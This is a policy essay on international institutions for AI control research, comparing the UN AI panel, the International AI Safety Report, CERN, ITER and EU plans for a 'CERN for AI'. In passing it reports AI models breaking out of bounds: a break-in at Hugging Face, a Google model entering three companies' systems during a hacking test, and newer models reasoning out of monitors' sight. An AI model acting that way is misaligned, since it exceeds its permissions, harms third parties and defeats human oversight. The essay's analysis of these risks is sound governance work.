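
### Two reports with the same chair

Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned after the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, published in February 2026. Over 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN nominated advisers. AISI provides the secretariat. As with the UN panel, the text does not need governments' approval. The United States backed the first edition, in 2025, but not the second, as Bengio confirmed to *Time* magazine.

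The UN panel and the safety report overlap considerably. Both review existing research, and both describe an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that wait for solid evidence may act too late and those that act early may choose the wrong measures. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI distinguishes itself from "one-off reports or time-limited initiatives", but the safety report has appeared twice, with two shorter updates in between. They differ more clearly in scope, as the safety report is about the risks of general-purpose AI, while the UN panel also covers the benefits of AI and its effects on schools, farming, jobs and human rights.

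The two reports can look further apart on control than they are. In February, the safety report concluded that current systems lacked the capabilities to cause a loss of control. In September, the UN panel found that the conditions for a loss of control had come together. The findings differ partly because the reports define the term differently. The safety report meant a situation with no clear path to regaining control, whereas the panel counts any situation in which people's control is no longer reliable. The break-in at Hugging Face fell well short of the first definition, since people stopped it. Governments that read both reports could easily miss this difference, and since the two bodies share a chair, they might at least agree on their terms.

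The UN panel has a stronger claim than the safety report to speak to the whole world. All UN member states can question its co-chairs in the General Assembly, up to twice a year. According to its July report, 118 countries, most of them in the global South, take no part in the major discussions of AI governance. The safety report relies on a smaller coalition, which can act quickly but may lose members, as it lost the US. Having two assessments is of limited help to research on control, because neither produces new experiments.

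### Ties to AI funders

Four days after the panel's warning, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges ‘Conflicts’ of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. He also reported that the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest after his investigation.

A conflict of interest is a reason to check someone's work, but does not show that the work is flawed. The September brief hardly favoured OpenAI. But interests can also affect a panel's choice of topics, which is harder to detect. In July, Tucker and colleagues had complained that the panel gave prominence to frontier AI and catastrophic risk, and that this matched the research interests of some of its best-known members. They did not doubt those members' integrity, but wanted to know how the panel had chosen its topics. The imbalance looks smaller in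 the report itself, where only two of the eight sections in the main review of the evidence deal largely with testing and controlling advanced systems. The others cover subjects such as inequality, disinformation and children's rights.

The panel's rules on conflicts of interest are weak. The UN General Assembly requires candidates to disclose all conflicts, and members to keep disclosing them, but it does not require the panel to publish the disclosures or a member with a conflict to stand aside. Tucker and colleagues found no declarations by individual members in the July report, and no account of how much each donor gave or on what conditions.

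The critics compare the AI panel's handling of conflicts of interest with that of three other bodies. The European Medicines Agency puts its experts' declarations in a searchable public database, and the World Health Organization discloses members' interests before meetings and reports. The IPCC keeps its forms confidential, but a standing committee reviews them and decides what to do about any conflict. The critics want the AI panel to have such a committee and also to publish its members' declarations in full.

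It would be difficult to separate the panel completely from the industry. Four of the 40 members have their main jobs at large US technology companies, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, and companies pay for much of the research in the field. Without such members, the panel would know less about how companies build frontier models. The panel's critics also have ties of their own. Dignum served on the UN advisory body that first recommended a scientific panel, and the website that published the critique has received money from the Omidyar Network. They disclosed both facts beneath the article, and the panel could publish similar disclosures for its members with little effort.

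### Whether a consensus body can keep up

One objection to bodies that work by consensus is that they are too slow for AI, and the panel's own figures support it. In one study it cites, the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete has been doubling every four to seven months. At that pace, if leading systems can complete one-hour tasks when one annual report appears, they will be able to complete tasks of three to eight hours by the next. Over a six-year climate assessment cycle, the length would grow more than a thousandfold even at the slower rate.

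The panel's founders anticipated part of this by requiring a yearly report and allowing briefs in between. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) had proposed a faster schedule, with working groups reporting every half-year, an update six months later and special reports on urgent topics. The September brief, published about two months after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, shows that the panel can move quickly.

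Thematic briefs are quicker to produce, but they go through less scientific scrutiny than annual reports, and the UN released this one as an "advance unedited version". The longer climate cycle gives hundreds of outsiders time to find mistakes. A quick brief on an incident suits a panel that is ready to correct itself, and in the July report the members committed to revision.

Some findings also stay current much longer than others. A benchmark score may be out of date within weeks, but companies will keep designing most of their own safety tests until someone changes that practice. An annual report is fast enough for such problems, and governments may give more weight to a finding agreed by experts from rival countries than to a quicker one from a single institute.

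The panel has less control over delays in getting evidence. It can review only evidence that others produce and release, and has no right to inspect a company's models or records. When Anthropic withheld most of what METR had found most informative about the pace of Anthropic's AI research, no assessment body could show that material to governments, however often it published.

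## CERN and ITER as models of shared research

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, carries out new research for many countries at once, which none of the UN's bodies on AI can do. People who want the same for AI often call for a "CERN for AI". GCSP, a security policy centre in Geneva, credits the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus with first proposing one in public, in 2017, and says the idea is still ambiguous. Such a body might train frontier models, build useful applications or study safety, and it might be a single site, a network or just a fund.

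ITER is an experimental fusion reactor under construction in the south of France. Its members include the United States, China and Russia, and it has gone much less smoothly than CERN.

### How twelve countries built CERN

Hoos and Irgens, two AI researchers who lead CAIRNE, a confederation of European AI laboratories, are campaigning for an AI laboratory modelled on CERN. In their account, many of Europe's best physicists were leaving for the United States after the Second World War, and no European country could match American or Soviet science alone. Governments therefore pooled their money to give physicists a reason to stay. The campaign gives Hoos and Irgens an interest in the comparison, but their account of the governments' motives is conventional.

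Kowarski reprints the main documents in *An account of the origin and beginnings of CERN*. In 1949 the French physicist Louis de Broglie proposed a shared European laboratory in a message to a cultural conference in Lausanne. UNESCO, the UN's scientific and cultural agency, passed a resolution supporting the idea the next year. In February 1952 a group of governments set up a provisional council to plan the laboratory, and by July 1953 they had a convention ready to sign. The twelve founders were Belgium, Denmark, France, West Germany, Greece, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and Yugoslavia.

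CERN's first accelerator started up in 1957, eight years after de Broglie's proposal. Within a year, physicists had used it to observe a rare particle decay that theory predicted but earlier experiments had missed. The laboratory's first great discovery came in 1973, 24 years after the proposal, when its physicists found neutral currents, a previously unseen way for one of the basic forces of nature to act.

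### CERN's rules

CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) limits the laboratory to research "of a pure scientific and fundamental character". CERN may not do work for military purposes, and it must publish its results or make them generally available. Member states, however, may withhold information if they think sharing it would harm their security. Staff may not take instructions from any government.

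Each CERN member pays in proportion to its national income, averaged over three years. The Council, where each member has one vote, can cap the share of the largest payers and reduce that of poorer countries. It adopts the budget by a two-thirds majority of the members voting. A country that falls more than about two years behind on its payments normally loses its vote. Existing members must agree unanimously to admit a new one.

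For 2026, CERN is collecting 1.23 billion Swiss francs from its 25 member states. Germany pays 20% of this and Estonia 0.17%, so Germany pays about 120 times as much for the same single vote. The Council decides by counting states alone, but the large payers have some protection earlier, in the Finance Committee. According to the cover page of CERN's *Annual Progress Report of the Organization for the seventy-first financial year 2025* (2026), the committee could recommend the report only if the states in favour also paid at least 51% of all contributions. Germany, the UK and France together pay 48.5%, so if all three object to something under that rule, almost every other member has to support it for the committee to recommend it.

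CERN also has rules for countries that would rather wait to join or stay out of some programmes. A country that joins late has to pay towards equipment the others have already paid for, and CERN uses the money to reduce the others' contributions. Members can choose which programmes to join, as long as they take part in at least one of the basic ones. They pay only for the programmes they choose, and generally vote only on those.

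### ITER and payment in components

ITER's designers want to show that fusion, the process that powers the sun, could work on an industrial scale. They plan to put 50 megawatts of heat into a plasma, a gas so hot that electrons separate from their atoms, and get 500 megawatts out. Governments first conceived the project in 1985, but the agreement establishing it took effect only in October 2007. The seven members are the EU, the United States, Russia, Japan, China, South Korea and India. The EU covers about 45% of the construction cost and the others about 9% each, according to the European Court of Auditors' *Annual report on EU joint undertakings* (2025). France, as host, pays a fifth of the EU's share, about as much as the United States contributes.

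ITER's members contribute mostly components. They divided the reactor's parts among themselves according to their interests and industrial strengths, and each part has a fixed value in credits. Fusion for Energy, the agency that manages the EU's contribution, describes the process in its *Final Accounts 2025* (2026). The agency orders a part from European companies, which usually deliver it straight to ITER. ITER checks the work at agreed milestones and then releases the credit. If a part costs twice as much as planned, the credit stays the same and the member covers the difference.

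Governments like this arrangement because they spend the money at home and their companies learn to make parts for fusion reactors, but it makes the supply chain very complicated. The reactor's divertor, which is exposed to some of the most intense heat, has 54 sections. According to Barabaschi (2025), in *Progress of ITER and its importance for fusion development*, Japan, Europe and Russia make the pieces, a Chinese-led group assembles them, and the finished sections go to France. Barabaschi, ITER's director-general, also reports that making the magnets took about 17 years and involved six of the seven members.

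Nobody knows exactly what ITER costs, because most members don't have to publish what they spend on their parts. ITER's *New baseline to prioritize robust start to exploitation* acknowledges this. A government can therefore have trouble finding out whether its partners are getting better value than it is.

### Why ITER is late and over budget

In 2016 ITER's managers planned to switch the machine on in 2025, but by October 2020 they were saying publicly that they could not. ITER (2024) blamed Covid, which closed factories and delayed shipping and inspections, as well as over-optimistic planning, poor quality in design and manufacturing, and parts that nobody had made before. Becoulet, a senior ITER scientist, also cited trouble with the nuclear regulator. Some of the most serious faults were in large finished parts. Sections of the steel vessel that will hold the plasma had edges too misshapen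 to weld together, and cooling pipes on the heat shields had cracked from corrosion.

The 2024 plan moved the main dates as follows.

| Milestone | 2016 plan | 2024 plan |
|---|---|---|
| First operation | 2025 (brief test) | 2034 (research) |
| Full magnetic energy | 2033 | 2036 |
| First use of deuterium–tritium, the fuel for power plants | 2035 | 2039 |
| End of project | 2042 | 2059 |

ITER's management stresses the delays of three and four years in the two middle rows because the test planned for 2025 would have had little scientific value, which is a fair point about the science. But Physics World's *ITER fusion reactor hit by massive decade-long delay and €5bn price hike* emphasises that first operation will come almost a decade late and some 50 years after the project began. The 17-year delay to the end of the project, taken from Science|Business' *Changes in the scope and milestones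 for ITER*, also matters to its funders.

Estimates of ITER's cost have risen with every revision. In 2010 the estimate for Europe's part of the construction was €6.6 billion, according to Research Professional News' *Auditors warn of Iter cost increase* (2014). Research Professional News' *Fusion and medicines projects downplay auditors' concerns* (2018) reported an increase of 82%. The European Commission estimated in 2017 that Europe's total bill up to 2035 would be €18.2 billion, and the latest figure for Europe's contribution is €25.8 billion, according to Feore's *Brussels bets on fusion power in race for potential €2 trillion global market* (2026). These estimates cover different periods and use different years' prices, so they do not show that the cost has quadrupled.

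The auditors found that the European agency had been slow to admit the increase. Its accounts for 2023 still used dates and costs from 2016, even though ITER had given up on the 2025 start three years earlier, and they "substantially underestimated" the final cost as a result. The auditors also warned that the EU's nuclear budget might not be able to sustain the higher contributions. A treaty obliges the EU to deliver its parts but not to fund them steadily, and the EU has already cut the agency's allocation for 2021–2027 by 18.9%, or about €1.05 billion.

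More recently, the work has gone well. ITER (2025) reported that the project was somewhat ahead of the 2024 schedule and below its planned cost. By July 2026, workers had installed six of the nine large modules that form the reactor's core, the sixth almost six months early (World Nuclear News, *In pictures*, 2026). They installed the seventh on 25 and 26 November, and the last two should follow by mid-2027 (Voltgrid News, *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift*, 2026). However, the schedule is only two years old, which makes it easier to keep to. The members have approved the overall timetable, but they have approved the costs only to the end of 2028, and their governments still had to confirm that cost approval when Barabaschi wrote.

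Russia still takes part in ITER, despite EU sanctions and a war in Ukraine that ended most of its other cooperation with the EU. Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia* (2026) describes the EU's continued reliance on Russian expertise and technology as a dilemma. Russia contributes components, which probably helps to explain why it remains. A country that contributed only cash would be easy to replace, but the other members would have to learn to make the parts that Russia supplies.

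### One machine or many chips

Countries had to build CERN together because an accelerator works only when all its parts are in one place. Chips are much easier to divide. Clusters in different countries can run different experiments, and a laboratory can rent more capacity for a month when it needs it. Training the largest models does take enormous numbers of chips working closely together, but most control research studies existing models, and running a model for an experiment takes far less compute than training it.

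Accelerators also stay useful for longer than chips. The proton synchrotron that CERN started in 1959 is still part of the chain of machines that feeds its largest collider. Data-centre chips may be uneconomic after five or six years, because newer ones do much more work for the same electricity. Suppose the compute needed to study frontier models doubles every year. If a laboratory took eight years to open, as CERN did, and installed only the compute that was enough at the start, it would have 1/256 of what it needed. It could avoid this by buying or renting chips at the last moment, but it would then need a growing budget, which is harder to get from governments than a steady one.

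ITER's worst delays came from parts that had to fit together. If one section of the vessel is out of shape, workers cannot weld it to the next, which delays the whole project. AI control research has less of this problem. A team in Canada can finish testing a monitor even if a team in Japan is a year late with its interpretability work. This makes a network of laboratories more practical for control research than for fusion, although teams would still need common methods to compare results.

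A joint programme could also adopt payment in kind, with governments lending compute or researchers rather than sending cash. If a country earned a fixed credit for every thousand chips it lent, however, it would lend its oldest ones. The programme could instead give credit for the amount of work the chips complete and, as ITER does, release the credit only after checking the work.

### Companies that are already ahead

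CERN studies particles that nobody owns. Its founders had rivals in America, but they never needed a competitor's permission to do an experiment. In AI, the scarcest resource is frontier models, which belong to companies. A public laboratory with plenty of chips but no access to these models would lack its main research instrument, as CERN would without an accelerator.

A joint laboratory could try to train its own frontier models. This looks hopeless on CERN's budget, because Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta were each spending tens of billions of dollars a year on data centres and other equipment by 2025. It might be possible with a much larger budget, but the laboratory would then be competing with the companies, and they might become less willing to share their safety work with it.

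Hoos and Irgens consider CERN's independence from industry one of the main reasons for its success. They point out that CERN relies only on public money, which protects its decisions from private interests. A control laboratory could also take only public money, but it would still depend on companies for access to models. A company that disliked a finding could delay or restrict access the next time, and researchers would know this when deciding what to publish. To be as independent as CERN, the laboratory would therefore need laws or contracts that guarantee access, which CERN never needed.

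Recruitment would also be harder. CERN could keep physicists in Europe because it had machines they could not use elsewhere, but the best AI researchers can join a company that pays more and has newer models. A public laboratory could offer them the freedom to publish and to compare models from several companies, which is hard to do from inside one of them. CERN's practice of hosting scientists temporarily may suit AI well, since a company researcher might accept a year's secondment but not a permanent move.

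ITER shows that a public project can stay useful after companies arrive. Fusion startups now promise power sooner than ITER's schedule suggests, and Barabaschi has said that ITER should give back to the private sector what it has achieved with public money. ITER (2026) reported that its council had noted progress in passing knowledge to private fusion companies. On 2 December, the European Commission set out plans to have the rules and finance for commercial fusion plants in place by 2034, the year ITER is due to begin research. But in fusion, knowledge passes mainly from a public project to younger companies, whereas AI companies know more than a public laboratory would and would have to teach it.

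### What the laboratory could publish

CERN's duty to publish was a bold commitment in 1953, when nuclear physics was closely associated with bombs. The founders made publishing safe mainly by choosing to study high-energy particles, which had little direct military use, rather than reactors or weapons. For the same reason, they gave up little by barring CERN from military work.

Control research is harder to separate from its uses. A method that makes agents follow instructions reliably will work for an army as well as for a hospital. A ban on military work would keep the laboratory from taking military contracts, but armed forces could still use its published research. Some results are also dangerous in themselves. For example, a paper on how to draw out a model's hidden ability to attack computer networks would help attackers as well as testers.

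Even harmless tests may have to stay private, because models can learn them once they are published. Physics does not have this problem, because the mass of the Higgs boson stays the same after CERN publishes it.

A control laboratory could follow CERN's founders and choose subjects it can publish safely, such as how to design monitors or measure how well they work. It would then have to leave much of the testing for dangerous abilities to someone else, although governments care a great deal about that testing. If it did such testing itself, it would have secrets, and members would have to agree which countries' staff could see them. CERN avoids this dispute because its results are for everyone. The national security exemption in CERN's convention does not solve the problem, because it covers only what members bring to the laboratory, not what the laboratory discovers.

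I would expect openness to survive as the normal rule with specified exceptions, but an absolute duty to publish does not carry over.

### A question that keeps changing

CERN's founders had such specific plans that they wrote the energies of the first two accelerators into its convention. ITER's main scientific goals have not changed despite its delays. Plasma will behave the same way in 2039 as it does now, so a result that arrives four years late will still be true, though it will cost more.

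Control researchers cannot plan that far ahead, because the models they study keep changing. AISI's tests showed that newer models can do much more of their reasoning without writing it out, so a monitor designed and tested on earlier models might miss a good deal of what later ones do. If a laboratory fixed its experiments ten years ahead, its results would probably describe models that nobody used any more.

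ITER shows how hard it is to change a design once parts have been made. Its managers recently switched the wall facing the plasma from beryllium to tungsten, for good reasons. By then, companies had made more than half of the blocks behind that wall, so engineers had to adapt the design of every type of panel to fit. Software is easier to change than reactor parts, but a programme on AI control can become just as rigid if its mandate or grants name particular methods.

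This objection has limits. Whichever model comes next, researchers will still face the question of how a person can check the work of a system that is better at the job than they are. A joint laboratory could concentrate on such problems and leave national AI institutes to test each new release, as long as it kept trying its methods on new models. CERN has also proved more flexible than its original treaty suggests. Members amended the convention in 1971 to allow several programmes, and the Council can add a new one if two-thirds of all members agree.

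### Money, votes and membership

CERN's financial rules are a better model for AI control research than its machines are. Countries that join late must pay towards equipment that has already been built, which reduces the temptation to let others pay first. The charge has no effect on countries that never join, and they can read CERN's papers for free. Countries join because they want their scientists to use the machines and take part in the work. Brazil, India and Pakistan are among ten countries that pay CERN a total of 44 million francs this year without being full members. A control laboratory would likewise need to offer members something besides its publications, perhaps compute, training or supervised access to models.

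A rule of one vote per country would be much harder to keep if the United States and China joined. American companies build many of the most capable models, and the US government is unlikely to let a majority of smaller countries decide what the laboratory may publish about those models. A scale based on national income would also give the United States by far the largest contribution. CERN's Council could cap it, and ITER avoids the issue by charging the United States and India the same share of construction costs, though the American economy is several times larger.

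CERN's rule that members can choose which programmes to join may be the most useful one to borrow. China and the United States could both join a programme on monitoring, for instance, while a smaller group of countries that trusted one another worked on dangerous abilities. Each group could set its own level of secrecy and fund and vote on its own work. Adopting CERN's requirement that every member join at least one basic programme would keep some research common to all of them.

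Governments could start a joint programme on AI control without waiting for a full treaty, as they did with CERN. CERN's convention took effect in September 1954, but its provisional council had already been planning the laboratory for two and a half years under a short 1952 agreement. Since an AI control programme would not have to design an accelerator first, it could begin experiments during the provisional stage.

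## The European Union's plans for a "CERN for AI"

In 2024 Ursula von der Leyen promised that Europe would pool its resources for AI research as it had for physics at CERN. She was seeking a second term as president of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and won it. The Commission has since started two projects that it compares to CERN: a small research scheme called RAISE and a far more expensive plan for data centres. Some supporters of the idea wanted a laboratory devoted to making AI trustworthy, which would have been much closer to a programme on AI control.

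### How the idea reached Brussels

Gary Marcus proposed a CERN for AI in 2017 because he thought university laboratories were too small to make real progress and companies were too interested in their own products. He wanted an international project to teach machines to read, which companies have since done without such a project. His argument holds up better for research that companies have less reason to do, such as how to prevent rare disasters.

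European researchers founded two networks the next year. ELLIS, the European Laboratory for Learning and Intelligent Systems, links strong university groups and trains doctoral students across borders. CLAIRE, the Confederation of Laboratories for AI Research in Europe, also wanted a central site with its own machines. CLAIRE is now called CAIRNE, the confederation that Hoos and Irgens lead. A central site matters less for control research than for physics, but it would be easier than a network to protect against theft.

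Both networks hoped to stop researchers from leaving Europe. *CERN for AI*, a 2024 report by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues for a think tank now called the Centre for Future Generations, found that only 71% of AI researchers who went to graduate school in Europe still worked there, and more than 13% had left for the United States. The report also quotes von der Leyen's promise of a European AI Research Council, which would pool resources in a way "similar to the approach taken with CERN". She wanted the council to help make Europe a global leader in AI innovation, so competitiveness was part of the plan from the start.

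### RAISE and the gigafactories

The promised council became RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe. The Commission launched it as a pilot in Copenhagen on 3 November 2025, with €107 million from Horizon Europe, the EU's research funding programme. RAISE is a virtual institute with no laboratory of its own. It pools money, data, computing power and researchers from existing institutions. One strand supports research on AI itself, including its safety, and the other helps scientists in fields such as medicine and climate research use AI. Control research therefore has a place in RAISE, alongside work on making AI more capable.

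The data centres are the larger project. In February 2025, von der Leyen announced InvestAI, a programme to mobilise €200 billion for AI, including €20 billion for "gigafactories". These are very large data centres that companies and researchers would use to develop advanced models. The Commission also compared this partnership between governments and companies to CERN, because it would give smaller firms and scientists access to machines they could not afford alone.

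By November 2026 the Commission was planning seven gigafactories and expected to mobilise about €30 billion for them, according to Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (2026). The Commission uses "mobilise" to cover attracting private investment as well as spending public funds, so the €30 billion is a target rather than a budget. The plan has also run late. In *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc’s first AI summit*, Stanciuc (2026) reported that it was not yet fully under way, partly because member states disagree over how much of the EU's 2028–2034 budget should go to competitiveness.

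### The Centre for Future Generations' design

The most detailed plan for a European laboratory comes from outside the Commission. In early 2025 the Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* turned the think tank's 2024 proposal into a blueprint for an institution. Its mission would be trustworthy general-purpose AI, meaning AI that hospitals, companies and governments can rely on. The laboratory would work in four areas:

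- basic research on interpretability and reliability;
- scaling up the most promising approaches into cutting-edge systems;
- applications for pressing social problems;
- hardware for responsible AI development.

Only the first of these is clearly control research. The second would support it, because a laboratory that trains its own models can examine their internal workings and training records without asking a company's permission. Juijn and colleagues argue that making frontier AI safe is an unsolved scientific problem that Europe can't solve by regulation alone or leave to foreign companies that need to make a profit.

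However, the planners also want the laboratory to improve Europe's competitiveness and security from its first day, and to be able eventually to push the limits of what AI can do. Governments can measure new companies and products much more easily than a disaster that did not happen, so if money ran short, the reliability research would probably be easier to cut than the applications.

The laboratory would take much of its organisation from ARPA (now DARPA), the American defence research agency. Programme managers at ARPA choose a problem, pay outside teams to work on it and can end projects that are not making progress. Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, recommended this approach in his 2024 report on Europe's economy. It suits control research well, because a method for monitoring one generation of models may fail on the next. A director could drop the method within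 weeks, whereas a committee might take longer than that just to review an application. But a good director would have to know what the newest models can do, and many of the people who know this best work for the companies that build them.

ARPA-style programmes avoid hiring researchers full-time so they can change direction easily. The Centre for Future Generations also wants some permanent teams, so it proposes two tracks. Programme directors would work openly with universities and companies, while in-house teams would do work that needs tight security or daily contact between researchers.

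Security would also come in layers. Programmes with different levels of security could run side by side, and protection would increase as the models became more capable. The laboratory would publish what it responsibly could, but protect its algorithms from industrial spies and guard its models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Layered security is a practical way to handle secrecy, a problem CERN's founders avoided by choosing subjects they could publish. Someone would still have to decide when a secure team's results were safe to share, and a cautious official could easily keep too much secret.

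A Member Representative Board of participating countries would have ultimate control, advised by two independent boards of experts. The Mission Alignment board would monitor whether the laboratory was keeping to its purpose, and the Scaling & Deployment board would monitor decisions about building and deploying larger systems. Because the experts could only advise, the countries could still release a model that the experts considered unsafe. However, the experts would give at least some of their feedback in public, which would make it harder for the countries to do so quietly.

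The first members would be the countries of the EU and the European Economic Area, and trusted partners such as the UK, Switzerland and Canada. The UK would bring AISI, whose tests of frontier models are among the most extensive by any government. Other countries could join later at membership levels that would limit their access to sensitive technology. The proposed founders do not include the United States or China, where nearly all frontier developers are based.

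The Centre for Future Generations recommends setting up the "CERN for AI" as a joint undertaking, a type of EU body that combines public money with partners from outside the EU institutions. A legal comparison it commissioned from The Good Lobby, a campaign group, found that this form would fit well because it is accountable and flexible. The form doesn't guarantee either quality, however. The agency that manages Europe's part of ITER is also a joint undertaking, and EU auditors found that it was slow to admit how far its costs had risen.

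### What the money would buy

Juijn and colleagues estimated that the laboratory would need €30–35 billion over its first three years, mainly for competitive computing power. That is €10–12 billion a year, roughly eight times what CERN collects from its members. The EU, member countries and selected companies would pay most of the money. The laboratory would get the rest from licensing technology, renting out its chips and industry funding for particular programmes.

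| | Centre for Future Generations' design | RAISE | Gigafactories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | €30–35 billion over three years | €107 million for the pilot | about €30 billion, public and private |
| Main purpose | trustworthy general-purpose AI | AI research and the use of AI in science | computing power |
| Who would do research | its own teams and outside groups | existing institutions | whoever obtains computing time |
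| State in late 2026 | proposal | pilot | planned, with delays |

The RAISE pilot has about 0.3% of the budget of the proposed laboratory. Even if the Commission spent all of it on control research, RAISE would be a useful grant programme but nothing like a CERN. The planned gigafactories could cost about as much as the whole laboratory, but they don't come with a research mission.

The EU was far behind Microsoft in computing power when the think tank made its proposal. In 2024 the EU's eight shared supercomputers had about 32,000 AI chips, many of them old, while Microsoft was reportedly aiming for the equivalent of 1.8 million by the end of that year. The EU then began a programme of smaller "AI factories", each of which could spend at most €400 million on computing. According to the Centre for Future Generations, this would buy and connect about 5,000 of Nvidia's best units at the time,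 each containing two chips.

At that price, €30 billion would buy about 750,000 chips, or a little over 100,000 for each of the seven gigafactories. This is a rough estimate, because chips have changed since and buildings and power also cost money. If it is close, 5% of the gigafactories' capacity would be about 37,500 chips, more than all the shared supercomputers had in 2024. That could support many control experiments, since few of them involve training a large model. The EU could reserve this share without building a separate laboratory.

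Researchers could use the chips to study open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, but to study the most capable closed models they would still need the agreement of the companies that developed them.

### Critics of the Commission's approach

The Centre for Future Generations criticised the AI factories on three grounds: they were too small and scattered for frontier work, their governance was not designed for increasingly autonomous systems, and they lacked a targeted research strategy. The gigafactories largely address the first criticism. The other two still apply, because building bigger data centres does not settle what to research or what to do if an experiment goes wrong.

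The gigafactories also lack the purely public funding that Hoos and Irgens value in CERN. Private investors will expect a return, so their managers will prefer customers who pay well and regularly to an academic team that needs thousands of chips for two weeks to find out why a model hides its reasoning. Unlike CERN, which exists to run physicists' experiments, a gigafactory would need an explicit rule to protect time for research.

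The Centre for Future Generations' proposal has some of this difficulty, because it also seeks industry money and rental income. Juijn and colleagues would screen private funders rigorously, but if the laboratory came to rely on them, it might find it awkward to publish research showing that one of their models was unsafe.

The Commission has sensible reasons for concentrating on data centres. European companies and universities need more chips whatever they use them for, and they now rent most of their computing from Amazon, Microsoft and Google. A government that relies on foreign companies in this way has little room to bargain with them. Private investors will also help to pay for data centres, because they can charge users, so the Commission can build far more with limited public money. Investors have no such reason to fund control research, whose published results would be free to everyone.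 This suggests spending scarce public money on that research.

The budget is stretched, judging by von der Leyen's figures. According to Xinhua, she told EU leaders in November that Europe needed at least €500 billion of investment for its wider aim of technological sovereignty, and she promised a financing proposal. The gigafactories amount to 6% of that sum, and the RAISE pilot to about 0.02%.

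### Relying on the AI Act

The Commission treats safety largely as a matter for regulation. Its technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said on 9 October that the AI Act was enough to deal with rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). The EU argues that the Act forces companies to assess and reduce risks, and that it can enforce this with huge fines or even bans (AFP's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (2026)).

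Virkkunen sees a need for international agreement as well as European law. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, relayed a report that she would keep seeking an international agreement on AI security despite American resistance. She also called for national AI safety organisations to cooperate more closely. Her position is consistent if the Act is meant to protect Europeans from companies that sell in Europe and an agreement is meant to reach everyone else.

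The Act may not cover the kind of incident that worried people in the summer. In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, Joana Soares (2026) reported that legal experts question how far the regulators' powers extend. Her example is a Google model that got into three real companies' systems while it was taking a test of its hacking skills. It had used information from the internet and guessed login details, which it treated as part of the exercise.

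The Act generally exempts research and testing that take place before a model goes on the market, but it also requires developers of the most capable models to assess serious risks that arise during development. If a model escaped from a test months before its release, a company and a regulator could disagree about whether the exemption applied. If it did, the Act would not cover the escape, although it would cover the model once released.

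Even on the broader reading, the law depends on research that it does not provide. Developers must evaluate their most capable models with state-of-the-art methods, but when the best available tests cannot rule out a dangerous ability, a company can comply fully and still not know whether its model is safe. The Commission can fine a company for failing to use a good test, but it cannot improve the available tests by issuing fines. Uuk also reported criticism that the Commission was enforcing the Act too slowly and with too few resources. The Act may therefore impose adequate legal duties, as Virkkunen argues, and still not provide enough protection.

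### The leaders' meeting in Dublin

EU heads of government held their first in-depth discussion of AI in Dublin on 13 November 2026, four days after the Paris declaration. António Costa, who chairs their meetings as president of the European Council, had asked them to consider competitiveness, "AI sovereignty" (less dependence on foreign technology) and Europe's contribution to international governance, according to The Brussels Times' *EU leaders to meet in Dublin for AI summit next week* (2026).

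Two guests briefed the leaders. Arthur Mensch, who runs the French AI company Mistral, spoke for the industry they hope to build. Geoffrey Hinton was due to discuss AI safety, cybersecurity, jobs and the effects on society, according to Xinhua's *EU leaders meet in Dublin to discuss AI, Ukraine peace talks* (2026). *‘Godfather of AI’ warns humanity could be ‘toast’* (Burne, 2026) reported his warning about what would happen if people could not control AI. Hinton had signed the scientists' letter a month earlier.

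The choice of guests gave safety and competitiveness equal weight, but the results favoured competitiveness. Costa wanted Europe to adopt AI faster, reduce its critical dependencies and attract more public and private investment. Von der Leyen described the seven gigafactories and promised her financing proposal for the leaders' next meeting. Emmanuel Macron announced that he and the Dutch prime minister would host European technology leaders in Paris on 2 December.

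On safety, Costa stressed supervision and international cooperation, and said the EU would return to the issue in February 2027. AI's impact on society will also be a central theme of the EU's Social Summit that year. Xinhua mentioned no money for safety research in its account of the results, but that does not mean the leaders rejected it. The meeting was informal, and such meetings do not normally adopt binding decisions, and the leaders also had to spend part of the day on peace talks over Ukraine.

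Costa expects the proposed European Competitiveness Fund, part of the 2028–2034 budget, to play a decisive role in paying for Europe's AI plans. If governments are still negotiating that budget in February, they could reserve some of the gigafactories' computing time for control research and fund the people who would use it.

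## Government AI institutes: joint testing and the Alignment Project

Several governments already have institutes that test advanced AI models, so they could study AI control together without waiting for a new laboratory. The UK and the US announced the first two in November 2023, and Japan set up a third in February 2024. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes these three as technical government bodies that focus on safety and have no regulatory powers. They can test a model before release if the company agrees, but they cannot demand access or stop the release.

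The institutes' budgets differed widely from the start. The British institute, now AISI, had about £100 million to last until 2030, while the American one had $10 million for 2024–25. Canada announced C$50 million for its own. The EU's AI Office also tests models, but unlike the institutes, it enforces a law, the AI Act.

### The international network

In November 2024, institutes and government offices met in San Francisco and founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its *Mission Statement* (2024) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. The membership had not changed by July 2026.

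After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* said the new focus reflected long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* highlighted the removal of that word, which the British and American institutes had already dropped from their own names. The official explanation doesn't mention politics, but the new name probably made it easier for the Trump administration to stay in the network.

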